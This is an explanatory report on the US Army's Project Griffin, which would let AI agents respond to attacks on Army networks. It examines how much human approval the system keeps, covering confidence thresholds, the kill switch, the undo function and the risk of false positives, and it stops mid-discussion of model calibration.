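# Human approval and AI autonomy in the US Army's Project Griffin

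## What is Project Griffin, and who runs it?

Project Griffin is a US Army pilot program to build software that detects and responds to attacks on the Army's computer networks faster than a human analyst could, for instance by cutting an infected computer off from the others. The Army opened the pilot to industry in August 2026 and chose two companies that October. It wants them to build a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), which will run on the Army's portion of the US military's network, the Department of War Information Network. Many officials still use that network's earlier name, the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN).

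The Army wants IRON so that it can respond to cyber threats faster. In a summary issued to companies in August and reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army said that sensors generate more data than analysts can piece together in time, and that intruders can exploit the lag between alert and reaction. At a conference that month, Wayne Sok, the product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, said that the Army now handles threats "at the human speed" and needs to do it "at the machine speed," according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

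The difficult part is deciding how much say a person keeps at that speed. Readers need some idea of how people defend a network now to understand the officials' statements about this.

### From alert to response

People who defend a network repeat the same routine all day. Programs called sensors run on individual computers and devices, watch the traffic between them, and raise an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst then judges whether the alert points to an attack. Often it is a false positive, meaning harmless activity wrongly flagged as an attack, such as a soldier logging in from a new posting or an administrator running an unusual but legitimate program. If the analyst decides that the attack is real, someone changes the network to stop it.

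Detection covers everything up to the analyst's verdict, and the response action is the change to the network. A needless response does more harm than a needless alert, which only wastes some of an analyst's time. It takes a working computer away from its user, who on a military network may be passing orders or moving supplies.

AI already does a fair amount of the threat detection at Army Cyber Command, the headquarters that operates and defends the Army's networks and conducts its cyber operations against adversaries. The command collects security data on a platform called Gabriel Nimbus. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from the command, describes two recent additions to the platform, NimbusAI, which analyzes the data, and GuardianGPT, which takes questions in plain English. Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads platform integration there, says that soldiers now spend less effort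 searching for threats and more on assessing those the software has already identified and deciding how to intercept them. The article is promotional and offers no measurements, but it makes clear that soldiers make the decisions.

Project Griffin is about deciding how to respond to what AI detects. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told reporters in April 2026, "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection," and asked how the Army could move from there to "a response action," according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

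Project Griffin relies on AI agents, software built on an AI model that can plan and carry out a series of steps with tools as well as answer questions. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) gives civilian examples, such as agents that schedule meetings or book tickets. On a network, the tools are security programs. An agent might read an alert, look up what else the suspect computer has done that day, compare the pattern with known attacks and order the computer to be isolated, all before an analyst has opened the ticket.

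Specialists distinguish two arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes the isolation and a person must approve it before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead unless a watching person stops it. If the supervisor is busy with something else, the attacker can carry on while an in-the-loop agent waits for approval, whereas all of an on-the-loop agent's mistakes take effect.

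Officials have been imprecise about which arrangement they want from Griffin. Pugh said in August that the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously," and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. Responding "in conjunction with" an operator could mean either arrangement. The Army's call to industry, published within two days of that speech, is more explicit. According to a summary in IC News, it seeks an "autonomous, AI-driven capability" that automatically executes defensive actions once suspicious behavior meets specified thresholds. The detailed terms of the solicitation determine which actions those are and under what conditions they are taken.

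### A wargame at the Pentagon

Griffin grew out of a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The Army had tried the format with technology companies once before, in September 2025, when Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, convened about 15 chief executives. That exercise led to Project ARIA, a group of AI efforts covering tools for front-line units, budgeting and supply chains. Pugh copied the model for cyber defense, and on April 27, 2026, Pugh's office hosted a half-day exercise at the Pentagon (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026).

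The scenario came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent group that designed and moderated the event. Breaking Defense reports that it is set in 2027, when an adversary in an Indo-Pacific crisis has begun attacking the American military's computer networks. The adversary uses AI to launch repeated salvos, adapting each to what the Army's defenders have just done. According to Pugh, the attacks arguably come faster than human defenders can follow.

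An exercise like this can establish little. Nobody simulated the attacks step by step. According to Breaking Defense, each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and then took questions from officers and officials. The Army was asking people whose companies sell automated defenses how to respond to an enemy that, in the scenario, humans could barely keep up with, so more automation was almost certain to come up. The event does show the mood of the Army's own leaders. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told reporters that asking people to "patch faster" had become unrealistic. If AI only augments the human, he added in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, "we're going to be more behind than we believe."

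Eubank also left with 19 points for improvement, none of which was a product. The largest was how much risk the command should let agents take, and whether that should change in wartime.

Fourteen companies almost certainly took part. The U.S. Army and Breaking Defense both give that number. Axios names twelve, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and says two more asked for anonymity. Only DefenseScoop reports 15, which it attributes to Pugh's August speech. But *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, a report on the same speech from AFCEA, which organized the conference, quotes Pugh as saying 14. The higher figure may be a slip, or a confusion with the 15 or so chief executives of the year before.

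### Three projects, one solicitation

After the exercise, Pugh's office listed about 20 capabilities the Army might pursue, then cut the list to three. Griffin is one of the three, which together make up the Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems program, or ARDS (AFCEA spells it "ARDIS").

Another is Panoptic Junction, which is older than the program. Roman (2025), in *Forging the Future*, describes it as a monitoring platform that learns how a system is built, works out where it is most vulnerable and points the monitoring tools at those places. The prototype detected malicious activity with an 87 percent success rate, after which Army Cyber Command began a 12-month pilot. The article does not give a false positive rate, and without one the 87 percent figure is a poor guide to how safe it would be to let such software act on its own conclusions. The question matters now because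 Pugh wants Panoptic Junction to "take action" as well, and to look into agents that deceive attackers. Panoptic Junction and Griffin are therefore less distinct than their separate names suggest, since both are moving from detection toward response.

The remaining project automates purple teams. In security work, a red team plays the attacker, a blue team plays the defender, and a purple team combines the two so that each learns from the other. The ARDS version would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and vendors.

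Griffin was the first of the new efforts to go out to industry. On August 19, 2026, Pugh told the TechNet Augusta conference in Georgia to expect a solicitation in the next day or so. It was public by August 21, and briefs were due by 5 p.m. Eastern on August 27, which gave companies only about a week to describe a system that will take actions on a military network. The schedule fits what Pugh had been saying since April, that the Army meant to buy and adjust what industry already had and could not accept "long acquisition pipelines."

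The Army received more than 100 submissions. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Pugh told the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army on October 12 that the Army had narrowed them to ten companies and then to two. The solicitation allowed the Army to limit the pitch round to seven companies, so if Pugh's ten refers to that round, the Army did not use the limit. Pugh withheld the names and promised them for that Friday, but they came more than a week later.

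The winners are Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that the awards have a combined value of $2.6 million and quotes the Army's announcement, which uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The Trump administration prefers that term, which does not indicate how capable the agents are. Amazon Web Services had taken part in April, but World Wide Technology is not among the twelve participants that Axios named.

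Keith Linenberger, a vice president at World Wide Technology, wrote on LinkedIn that the company and its partner, Crogl, would connect AI agents to the data and tools that cyber teams already use. He called the work a prototype, and the $2.6 million price also suggests one. That sum covers the trial and gives little indication of what it would cost to have agents read the Army's alerts around the clock. In August, Sok had warned bidders against a pilot that "looks great" but is followed by an inflated bill for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

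In early December 2026 the October announcement was still the latest public news of the pilot.

### Who does what

Pugh is the project's public face and largely its originator. As principal cyber advisor, Pugh counsels the secretary of the Army and the chief of staff on cyber readiness, budgets, capabilities and strategy. Pugh can start a project, as with this one, but others buy the system and a third group will operate it.

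Col. David Bergmann, the project manager for cyber warfare within the Army's acquisition portfolio for intelligence and spectrum warfare, is responsible for the buying. Sok's office, which handles defensive cyber warfare, reports to him. The Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground issued the solicitation on their behalf.

Army Cyber Command is responsible for operating Project Griffin. At the October meeting, Eubank said that a unit called Task Force Secure, led by a lieutenant colonel, would run the capability, DefenseScoop reported that day.

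This split affects who decides what the agents may do alone. An acquisition office can require that a system include certain controls, such as a way to halt it, but whoever operates the network decides how strictly to set them day to day. According to DefenseScoop, the solicitation leaves the settings to "Pentagon and Army administrators," a term broad enough to cover many offices.

### Task Force Lexington is a separate effort

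Much of the press coverage of Army AI agents is about Task Force Lexington, not Project Griffin. Lexington is a team of about ten people inside Army Cyber Command, formed in April 2026, that builds and trains the command's own agents. The team gives each agent a work role from the human cyber force, such as host analyst or data engineer, and trains it to the standard that people in that role must meet. Headlines about Army agents learning jobs refer to Lexington. A typical example, TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, describes Lexington's agents and their job qualifications throughout and never mentions Griffin.

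The confusion is easy to understand. Lexington and the tabletop exercise date from the same month. On August 19, Eubank revealed the task force and Pugh described Griffin at the same conference. Lexington's agents also work in the Army's part of the DODIN, and both Lexington and Task Force Secure belong to Eubank's command.

However, Griffin buys its technology from commercial vendors, while Lexington has "purposely" avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their token costs, as Eubank explained in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Lexington does have support from industry.

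They differ more sharply in what officials have said about human control. Eubank's best-known statement, that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent had been left to assume it on its own, was about the agents the command had in August. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank also describes people as "in and on the loop," which doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements that matter most here. Griffin's solicitation calls for automatic responses, so these assurances don't establish that a person will answer for each of IRON's actions beforehand. Eubank may still hold IRON to Lexington's rule, since Eubank's own officers will run it, but in August the Army had not yet chosen who would build it.

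Army Cyber Command has another agent program, ECHOTRIBBLE, which is easier to distinguish from Griffin because Griffin's agents are for the Army's own network. Biddle obtained documents in which the command tells potential contractors that ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, with agents that would move through an adversary's systems and disable or delete what they find there.

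## Which actions would IRON take by itself, and which need a person?

The two fullest public accounts of the IRON solicitation, DefenseScoop's report and the summary in IC News, do not specify which response actions IRON would take by itself and which would need a person. The notice is on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting site, and the longer call for solutions that accompanies it may contain such a list. The public accounts do give the order in which IRON should work and some of the actions it should take, which is enough to see where a person could step in and which mistakes would do the most harm.

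### One laptop, from alert to ticket

Suppose a supply sergeant's account signs in on the sergeant's Army laptop at 2:10 a.m. and, within a minute, tries to open files on 30 servers it has never used. A thief may have the sergeant's password and control of the laptop, or the sergeant may have landed yesterday in Poland, where it is 8:10 a.m., and be running a new inventory script from a colleague.

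IRON would start by taking in alerts from various sources, which the Army wants it to do "in near real-time." One sensor flags the odd hour of the sign-in and another flags the burst of connections. Neither alert means much alone, since soldiers work at night and scripts open a lot of files. IRON could analyze the two together, whereas today they might go to two different analysts.

IRON would then gather context. The Army calls it a "core decision-making context filter," meaning that it sits between the alerts and the tools that act on them. Useful context would include the account's past sign-ins, whether other laptops show the same pattern, and what the 30 servers hold.

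World Wide Technology (WWT), one of the two companies the Army chose, has published a design for corporate networks that gives an idea of how this step might work. *The Speed Problem*, a WWT essay that went online before the Army's call, describes a system named ARGUS. When something trips a detector, ARGUS queries every relevant source at once, including the laptop's security software, the login service and the network's traffic records. WWT suggests waiting about five seconds for replies. ARGUS then works with whatever has come back and lowers its confidence score if anything is missing. ARGUS is not Army policy, and neither WWT nor the Army has said that Griffin will use it. The public accounts give no time limit for IRON.

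An analyst could find out by phoning the sergeant. IRON would have to find the answer in data, and the Army's summary mentions only connections to security alerts and security tools. If the travel orders are in a personnel system that IRON cannot read, it would assess the alert without taking the travel to Poland into account.

After gathering context, IRON has to classify the activity as an attack or a false positive. The Army asks for a system that can do this "intelligently," but the public accounts give no accuracy target. Telling the two apart is hard on a big network. *IRSDA* (2025), a paper on automated responses to intrusions, notes that detection systems may produce many false positives, particularly in large deployments.

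Part of the difficulty is that even an accurate system can raise many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that 10,000 alerts arrive in a day, ten of them come from real attacks, and IRON correctly classifies 99 percent of both the attacks and the harmless events. It would catch nearly all of the ten attacks, but it would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless events. If it acted on every flag, about ten of every eleven actions would affect someone like the sergeant in Poland.

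A confidence threshold is supposed to prevent this. IRON would take a given action only when its certainty reached a level that administrators can adjust. The public accounts contain no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. If the sergeant's case scores 85 out of 100, a temporary block requires 70, and isolation requires 90, IRON could block the laptop's connections to the 30 servers but could not isolate the laptop. It might then drop the isolation or request an analyst's approval for it. Human approval would fit most naturally at this point, but neither public account mentions an approval step here.

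The Army's summary also describes an earlier step, in which IRON analyzes context once suspicious behavior meets "specified thresholds." DefenseScoop, by contrast, describes thresholds that determine the level of response. There may be two kinds of threshold, one that triggers closer analysis and one that determines the response.

If the case scores 95 and IRON goes ahead with isolation, it sends a command to a policy enforcement point, an existing security tool that cuts the laptop off. DefenseScoop's two examples are Tychon, which manages laptops, servers and other devices, and Microsoft Defender, an antivirus tool.

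The term comes from zero trust, a security approach that assumes intruders are already inside the network. In the National Security Agency's zero trust guidance, *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, a central "policy decision point" evaluates access requests against the owner's rules, and enforcement points apply the decision. In the sergeant's case, IRON makes the decision and Defender enforces it.

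This division gives the Army a second place to set limits. If IRON's Defender account has no permission to isolate servers, IRON cannot isolate one at any level of confidence. The Army has not said publicly whether it will restrict IRON this way.

According to the LinkedIn post that Harper quotes, WWT will build its own links between agents and tools using APIs and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). APIs let programs exchange commands, and MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A tool can accept a command but fail to carry it out, so WWT wants a separate source of data to confirm every result. For an isolated laptop, that could mean checking that it has stopped sending its regular signal over the network.

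Finally, IRON opens or updates a service ticket, which is a help-desk record. When the sergeant calls from Poland to ask why the laptop isn't working, a technician can look up what happened. But a ticket for an action already taken doesn't give anyone the chance to refuse it. The Army's requirement also covers only "every action taken," so it would not produce a ticket if IRON dismissed the two alerts as harmless when there really was a thief.

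### The actions the Army has named

DefenseScoop reports that IRON's commands cover seven functions for now, and names two of them, temporary firewall blocks and patching. IC News gives isolating hosts (computers on the network) and blocking malicious traffic as examples of IRON's responses. A firewall block is one way of blocking traffic, so the examples may overlap, and the two accounts together probably cover three or four of the seven functions.

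None of the named actions deals with accounts, which is a gap in a case like the sergeant's. Isolating the laptop stops a thief who is working through it, but if the thief has the password, they can try that password again from another computer.

WWT considers account measures the most precise tools a defender has, and the most neglected. They include asking the user for further proof of identity, ending the current session, canceling the digital tokens that keep someone signed in, and locking the account. According to WWT, ending a session is less disruptive than isolating a computer and often works as well. A sergeant who is really in Poland would sign in again and carry on. At least one of the unnamed functions is probably an account measure.

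Harper quotes Pugh as saying in October that the Army will use AI tools to "detect, divert and deceive threat actors." Pugh was probably describing the wider ARDS program, because Breaking Defense (2026) lists deception agents as a separate effort from Griffin. If the statement does cover Griffin, steering an intruder toward decoys might be another action for IRON.

### What a wrong action would break

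The public accounts do not rank the named actions by the harm they could do. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, not Army policy. It assumes in each case that IRON has mistaken harmless activity for an attack.

A **temporary firewall block** stops traffic that matches a rule, such as traffic from a particular address, until the rule expires. Mistakenly blocking one outside address stops any legitimate traffic using it, though often there is none. The damage is greater if the address belongs to a cloud provider that hosts hundreds of services, or if the firewall guards a whole base. In either case, the error ends when the rule expires, even if nobody notices it. Temporary blocks are therefore the easiest of the named actions to automate, but they are also among the weakest because many attackers can switch to another address.

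A mistaken traffic block with no time limit lasts until somebody finds it. WWT's network measures range from redirecting computers that try to contact an attacker's server to a "null route," which makes routers discard everything bound for a chosen set of addresses. A wrong null route can cut off every user behind those routers. WWT calls network measures the fastest and most reversible kind, and an administrator can delete a bad rule in seconds. Finding the rule may take far longer, because affected users see only that an application has stopped working and may well blame the application. Deleting the rule also can't undo the delay to a supply request that has already arrived too late.

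The effect of isolating a host depends almost entirely on which host it is. Isolating the sergeant's laptop by mistake interrupts one person's work for some hours, though the effect could be more serious if that person is passing orders at the time. Isolating a server that checks passwords could lock out a whole headquarters. Isolation tools usually keep one channel open so that an administrator can easily release the computer remotely once someone has recognized the mistake. WWT still treats full isolation as a last resort on a laptop or server. It would first try stopping the suspicious program, then quarantining the file, copying the computer's memory as evidence, and restricting the computer to part of the network.

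**Patching.** A patch is an update that fixes a flaw in a program. It helps keep new intruders out but does not necessarily remove one who is already inside, and it would not stop an intruder from using the sergeant's stolen password. A bad patch could do more damage than any other mistake on the list. It may break older software that a unit depends on or leave a computer unable to start, and an automated system could send it to thousands of machines at once. A computer that will not start cannot receive a remote command to undo the change.

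Of the named actions, patching therefore has the strongest case for human approval, and there is usually time to get it. Waiting is harder when attackers are already exploiting a flaw across the network, but even then a temporary block may hold them off while someone tests the patch on a few machines. WWT's design goes further and leaves all repairs to people. Its automation ends at containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading.

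Sorting the seven functions into automatic ones and ones that need approval would be too crude. Isolating one computer may be minor and isolating another drastic, and a block can cover one address or half a base. WWT agrees, arguing that the importance of the machine and the "blast radius," meaning how far an action's effects spread, must determine what the system does alone and what a person must approve. Its essay says, from the author's experience, that letting any detected threat trigger a response "produces self-inflicted outages." WWT gives no cases or figures and sells this kind of work, so its testimony carries some weight, but not much.

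Such a rule only works if the system has a reliable record of which machines matter. WWT's author has never seen a near-perfect inventory, and advises companies to assume the worst about any machine they cannot identify. For IRON, that could mean asking a person before isolating an unknown computer. That would be sensible, but analysts would get many requests if the Army's records are poor.

WWT also recommends that a company automate gradually, starting with account measures, then isolating less important computers automatically, and later extending automation to the rest of the network, with mandatory human approval for critical machines. WWT thinks the account measures could be running within months, but it also warns that connecting all the tools will take more than a year "before a single autonomous action fires." That warning is hard to reconcile with the estimate of months, and even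 harder with the Army's desire for quick results from a small pilot.

All of this counts only the harm done by acting wrongly, but waiting also does harm when the attack is real. WWT says that intrusions which once took skilled attackers days or weeks now take minutes. If a thief has taken over the sergeant's account, the thief may copy files from all 30 servers while the request for approval sits in a queue, and nobody can get a stolen secret back. Whether a person should approve an action therefore depends on more than how hard the action is to reverse, because the harm from a delay can also be irreversible.

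IRON and an analyst should probably share the response to the sergeant's laptop. IRON would immediately but briefly block the laptop from reaching the servers, which would do little harm if the sergeant is in Poland and would protect the files if not. An analyst would then decide whether to isolate the laptop, perhaps after a phone call. This would not work against an attack that had already spread to hundreds of machines, because there would be too many calls to make.

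### Earlier designs for automated response

Engineers have designed sequences like IRON's for more than a decade. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency began a project called Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense. Their reason was much the same as the Army's now, that human defenders could not keep up with the speed and volume of attacks. IACD (2016), the project's reference architecture, divides the work into sensing, sense-making, decision-making and acting. These stages follow the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model for making fast decisions.

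The sergeant's laptop would have passed through much the same steps. A sensor reports an event, and the system adds information from other sources. A "decision-making engine" selects a course of action, such as quarantining a computer or blocking all traffic from an internet address. Other components translate that choice into commands for particular devices.

The IACD architecture describes a person's role more clearly than the public accounts of IRON do. At the decision stage, an organization's policies may require the system to notify and involve "a human decision maker." The project's engineers also wanted "dial-able levels of automation," so that an organization could begin cautiously and automate more as its trust grew. The network's owner, not the designers, decided whether a person had to approve a given action.

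The organization's policies and processes also determined what the system did at each stage, so an administrator could, at least in principle, read them and predict how it would treat the laptop. Project Griffin would put AI agents into that sequence. An agent that pieces together the context of an unfamiliar case may handle attacks that no rule covers, but its choices are harder to predict. Approving a list of permitted actions beforehand gives the Army less assurance when it cannot tell which of them an agent will choose.

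Over the next decade, companies sold products called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). WWT's author, who has built such systems, says that most organizations use them as "a glorified ticketing system with API calls." The software collects information, and then a person decides and acts. If that is right, most owners have been able to automate responses for years but have rarely done so. One likely reason is fear of outages. Another, according to WWT, is office politics, because the security team often has no authority over machines that other departments own.

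The Pentagon has also bought cautious automation. *Respond Software*, a catalog page from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, describes software meant to serve as a "virtual tier one operator" for the DODIN. Tier one analysts are the first to look at alerts. The page says the product acts "autonomously," but the work it lists is sorting and investigating alerts, and the software does not change the network. IRON's distinctive task starts after that investigation.

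People could also make one large decision and have software carry it out everywhere. US Cyber Command sets graduated levels of security for military networks, called Cyber Protection Conditions. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025), a paper with a coauthor at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that units still apply these levels largely by hand, inconsistently and with errors. The researchers built a prototype that enforces the rules automatically, isolates compromised sections of a network and checks that the changes took effect. In such a system, a person can be responsible for the order without approving each step. The Army could run IRON the same way, with an officer loosening IRON's limits during an attack and tightening them afterward.

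### "Automatically" or "in conjunction with a human operator"?

Official descriptions of Griffin leave open how much autonomy the Army wants. In the solicitation, the Army asks for a system that can "automatically execute defensive actions." AFCEA reports that Pugh spoke in Augusta of letting the agents "autonomously respond in conjunction with a human operator" and "perhaps in the future" letting them respond "even autonomously." He used "autonomously" in both cases, so he apparently considered a response autonomous in some sense even when the agents work with an operator.

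WWT calls a system AI-assisted if a person approved the containment, and autonomous if the system carried out the containment and then told a person. The solicitation describes an autonomous system by that test, while Pugh's sentence could describe either.

Pugh may have been describing a timetable in which the companies would build a system that can act automatically, and the Army would at first require an analyst's approval, then drop the requirement as confidence grew. Adjustable thresholds and Pugh's phrase "perhaps in the future" would both fit such a plan. DefenseScoop reports that Eubank has described reducing the guardrails on Task Force Lexington's agents step by step, though that is a different program. If so, an analyst would have to approve isolating the sergeant's laptop during the pilot, but perhaps not a year later. But the public accounts of the solicitation never mention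 approval, which would be a strange omission if every action in the pilot required it.

Or the two descriptions may apply to different actions, so that IRON would impose a temporary block by itself but ask before isolating a server. The solicitation's response tiers and the comparison of harms above seem to support this reading. But in DefenseScoop's paraphrase, the kill switch must be able to stop "pending autonomous actions at higher tiers." This wording suggests that even the more serious responses may go ahead after a short delay unless someone stops them, since an action that is both pending and autonomous is presumably not waiting for approval. If a person had to approve each of these actions, an analyst could stop one by withholding approval, without a kill switch.

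A looser reading of "in conjunction" fits that wording better. The operator would set the thresholds, watch the system and step in when necessary, which is a human on the loop. At a score of 95, Defender would isolate the laptop, and an analyst would find out in time to release it, or to cancel the isolation before it happened if the Army had put isolation in a tier with a delay. Pugh's later stage, "even autonomously," would then mean a system that runs with nobody watching.

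The two statements may also never have been meant to match. Pugh, who advises the Army's leaders, was introducing a project and framed the sentence as a question about how to automate, while the contracting office was telling companies what to build. Pugh also acknowledged at the time that autonomous responses raised policy and legal questions. An official who expects those questions to take time has good reason to mention the operator.

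Pugh's other remarks don't settle the matter. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in August 2025 Pugh thought it important to keep a human in the loop and described AI as a supplement for an individual, calling this "more of my personal take than an Army take." Pugh's example was finding malicious code, not changing a network in response to it. The October 2026 statement about the contract awards doesn't mention an operator, but it is poor evidence of a steady retreat from human approval because it was short and written to celebrate two contracts.

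The supervisory reading is the most likely given the public wording, perhaps combined with a cautious start. A requirement that a person approve every action fits the wording worst, because it would leave very little of the automatic execution that the Army asked companies to provide. The companies will probably have to build a system that can isolate the sergeant's laptop without human approval, but the Army's administrators will decide whether to let it do so.

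## How do confidence thresholds, the kill switch and the undo function keep people in charge?

According to DefenseScoop, the solicitation requires that administrators be able to set, adjust and audit IRON's confidence thresholds by hand. IRON's responses are divided into tiers, each with its own conditions for acting, and administrators must have a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. An "undo" function must reverse commands the agents have sent to security tools. According to IC News, IRON's service tickets must also form a complete audit trail.

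None of these controls requires a person to approve the response to a particular alert. An administrator who sets the isolation threshold at 90 on Monday is deciding whether a laptop will be isolated early on Thursday morning, without knowing whose laptop it is or what the user is doing. A person still makes the judgment, but makes it earlier and for thousands of cases at once.

IACD, the earlier Homeland Security and NSA project, set out to move defenders "outside the response loop" and have them plan and approve responses instead. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) argue that some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response, and sometimes even to supervise. Both work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They propose that operators state in advance how they weigh costs, benefits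 and risks to the mission, so that the system can choose responses on that basis.

Setting a confidence threshold gives people real control only if they can foresee what it will do. A small change to the threshold can have surprisingly large effects.

### What a stricter threshold changes

Suppose a less accurate system handles the earlier example of a day with 10,000 alerts, ten of them real attacks. With a loose threshold, it catches nine of the attacks (90 percent) and wrongly flags about 100 of the harmless alerts (1 percent). It acts automatically on all of these roughly 109 alerts, so about 8 percent of its actions are right.

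Administrators then raise the threshold. The system now catches 60 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless events. It acts on six attacks and one harmless event, so about 86 percent of its actions are right. The other four attacks get no automatic response, and people have to find them.

Three of those four attacks may be fairly easy to find. If every alert that passes the strict threshold also passes the loose one, three attacks and about 99 false alarms fall between the two, and an analyst can review those 102 or so alerts. The fourth attack scored below even the loose threshold and is among nearly 9,900 alerts that nobody has much reason to open. It would therefore make sense to use both thresholds, the strict one for acting and the loose one for calling an analyst. The adjustable thresholds in the solicitation could probably work this way, though this does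 not appear in the public accounts.

The loose setting's error rates are close to the best in a recent experiment, so they are less pessimistic than they may look. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario and let them search the network's logs before dismissing each alert or passing it to an analyst. They tried five standard ways of organizing an agent, and each missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. Their own design, AIDA, missed 3.1 percent. In AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third rules on the dispute.

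The published figures imply that AIDA also passed on to analysts about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a little over 1 percent. That is an excellent result in a sample where nearly one alert in five belonged to an attack. But if only ten of 10,000 daily alerts belonged to attacks, the same error rates would again mean that only about 8 percent of the alerts passed on were real. Analysts can sort those out, but a system that automatically isolated a computer for each one would do so wrongly more than 100 times a day.

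The experiment was also narrow. In the sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule flagged anything harmless. On a network where attacks and ordinary work trigger the same rules, AIDA might do considerably worse.

### When is it worth acting without waiting?

A simple rule for choosing a threshold uses three quantities: *p*, the probability that an alert is a real attack; *C*, the harm done by a wrong action; and *L*, the extra harm an attack does while a person decides.

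Acting at once costs *C* if the alert is false, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Waiting costs *L* if the attack is real, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting at once is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

This is a textbook rule, not the Army's formula. The public accounts do not say how administrators will choose IRON's thresholds.

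For an ordinary laptop, suppose that a wrong isolation does 1 unit of harm and a delay does 20, because a thief could copy many files in that time. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5 percent. For a mission server, suppose that a wrong isolation does 200 units of harm and a delay does 50, which makes the threshold 200/250, or 80 percent. The choice of unit is arbitrary because only the ratio of the two harms matters. A 5 percent threshold would be reckless on the server, even though a delay does more harm there than on the laptop.

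In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) derive the same formula for a less drastic decision, whether to investigate an alert further or close it. They assume that missing an attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1 percent. They also send alerts that score just below the threshold to an analyst.

If a wrong action would do almost no harm, the confidence threshold falls almost to zero. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, once recommended automating such actions first. CISA's *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper*, now in the agency's archive of possibly outdated material, covers responses to signs of known attackers. It defines an automated action as "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely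 to disrupt operations, whether or not the intelligence behind it is correct. People already accept many such actions on their own computers. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) gives antivirus software as an example.

In the example of 10,000 alerts, the loose setting is too loose for laptops, even though 8 percent of its actions were right and a laptop requires only 5 percent. The 102 alerts that the loose setting adds contain only three attacks, or about 3 percent. Acting on them would cause 99 units of harm through wrong isolations and prevent 60. Administrators need to look at the alerts nearest the threshold, because an average over everything above it hides the alerts that aren't worth acting on. Of the strict setting's seven actions, 86 percent were right, which is easily enough for a laptop and just enough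 for the mission server, though some of the seven may fall short individually.

The right threshold also depends on how quickly people respond. WWT calls the human "the bottleneck" against an attacker working at machine speed. Slow approval is a reason to speed up approval as well as to automate more. If harm grows steadily with the wait, and the Army could get an analyst's answer in a tenth of the time, *L* for the laptop would fall from 20 to 2. The threshold would then rise from 5 percent to 33 percent, and IRON would leave more cases to the analyst.

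Anyone who sets a confidence threshold is implicitly putting a number on the harm of an interrupted mission, even though nobody can measure that harm. An administrator who requires 90 percent confidence before isolating any computer is treating a wrong isolation as nine times as harmful as a delay in isolating a compromised one, whether the computer is a general's server or a spare laptop. Writing these estimates down at least lets other people challenge them.

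A more serious weakness is that the rule assumes the chosen action will stop the attack. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that an AI model may identify the wrong attack technique with high confidence and so trigger the wrong containment. Even if IRON is right about the sergeant's laptop, isolating it does little to stop a thief who has the password. *L* should include only the harm that the action would prevent.

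### Does 90 percent confidence mean 90 percent?

The rule requires the confidence score to be a probability, but the score may not match how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 judgments it makes at 90 percent confidence are correct. The public accounts do not describe how IRON would produce its scores. The scores could come from an AI model's own stated confidence, a separate statistical detector, or both.

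AI models vary widely in how well they judge their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Each model's score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25 percent each time.

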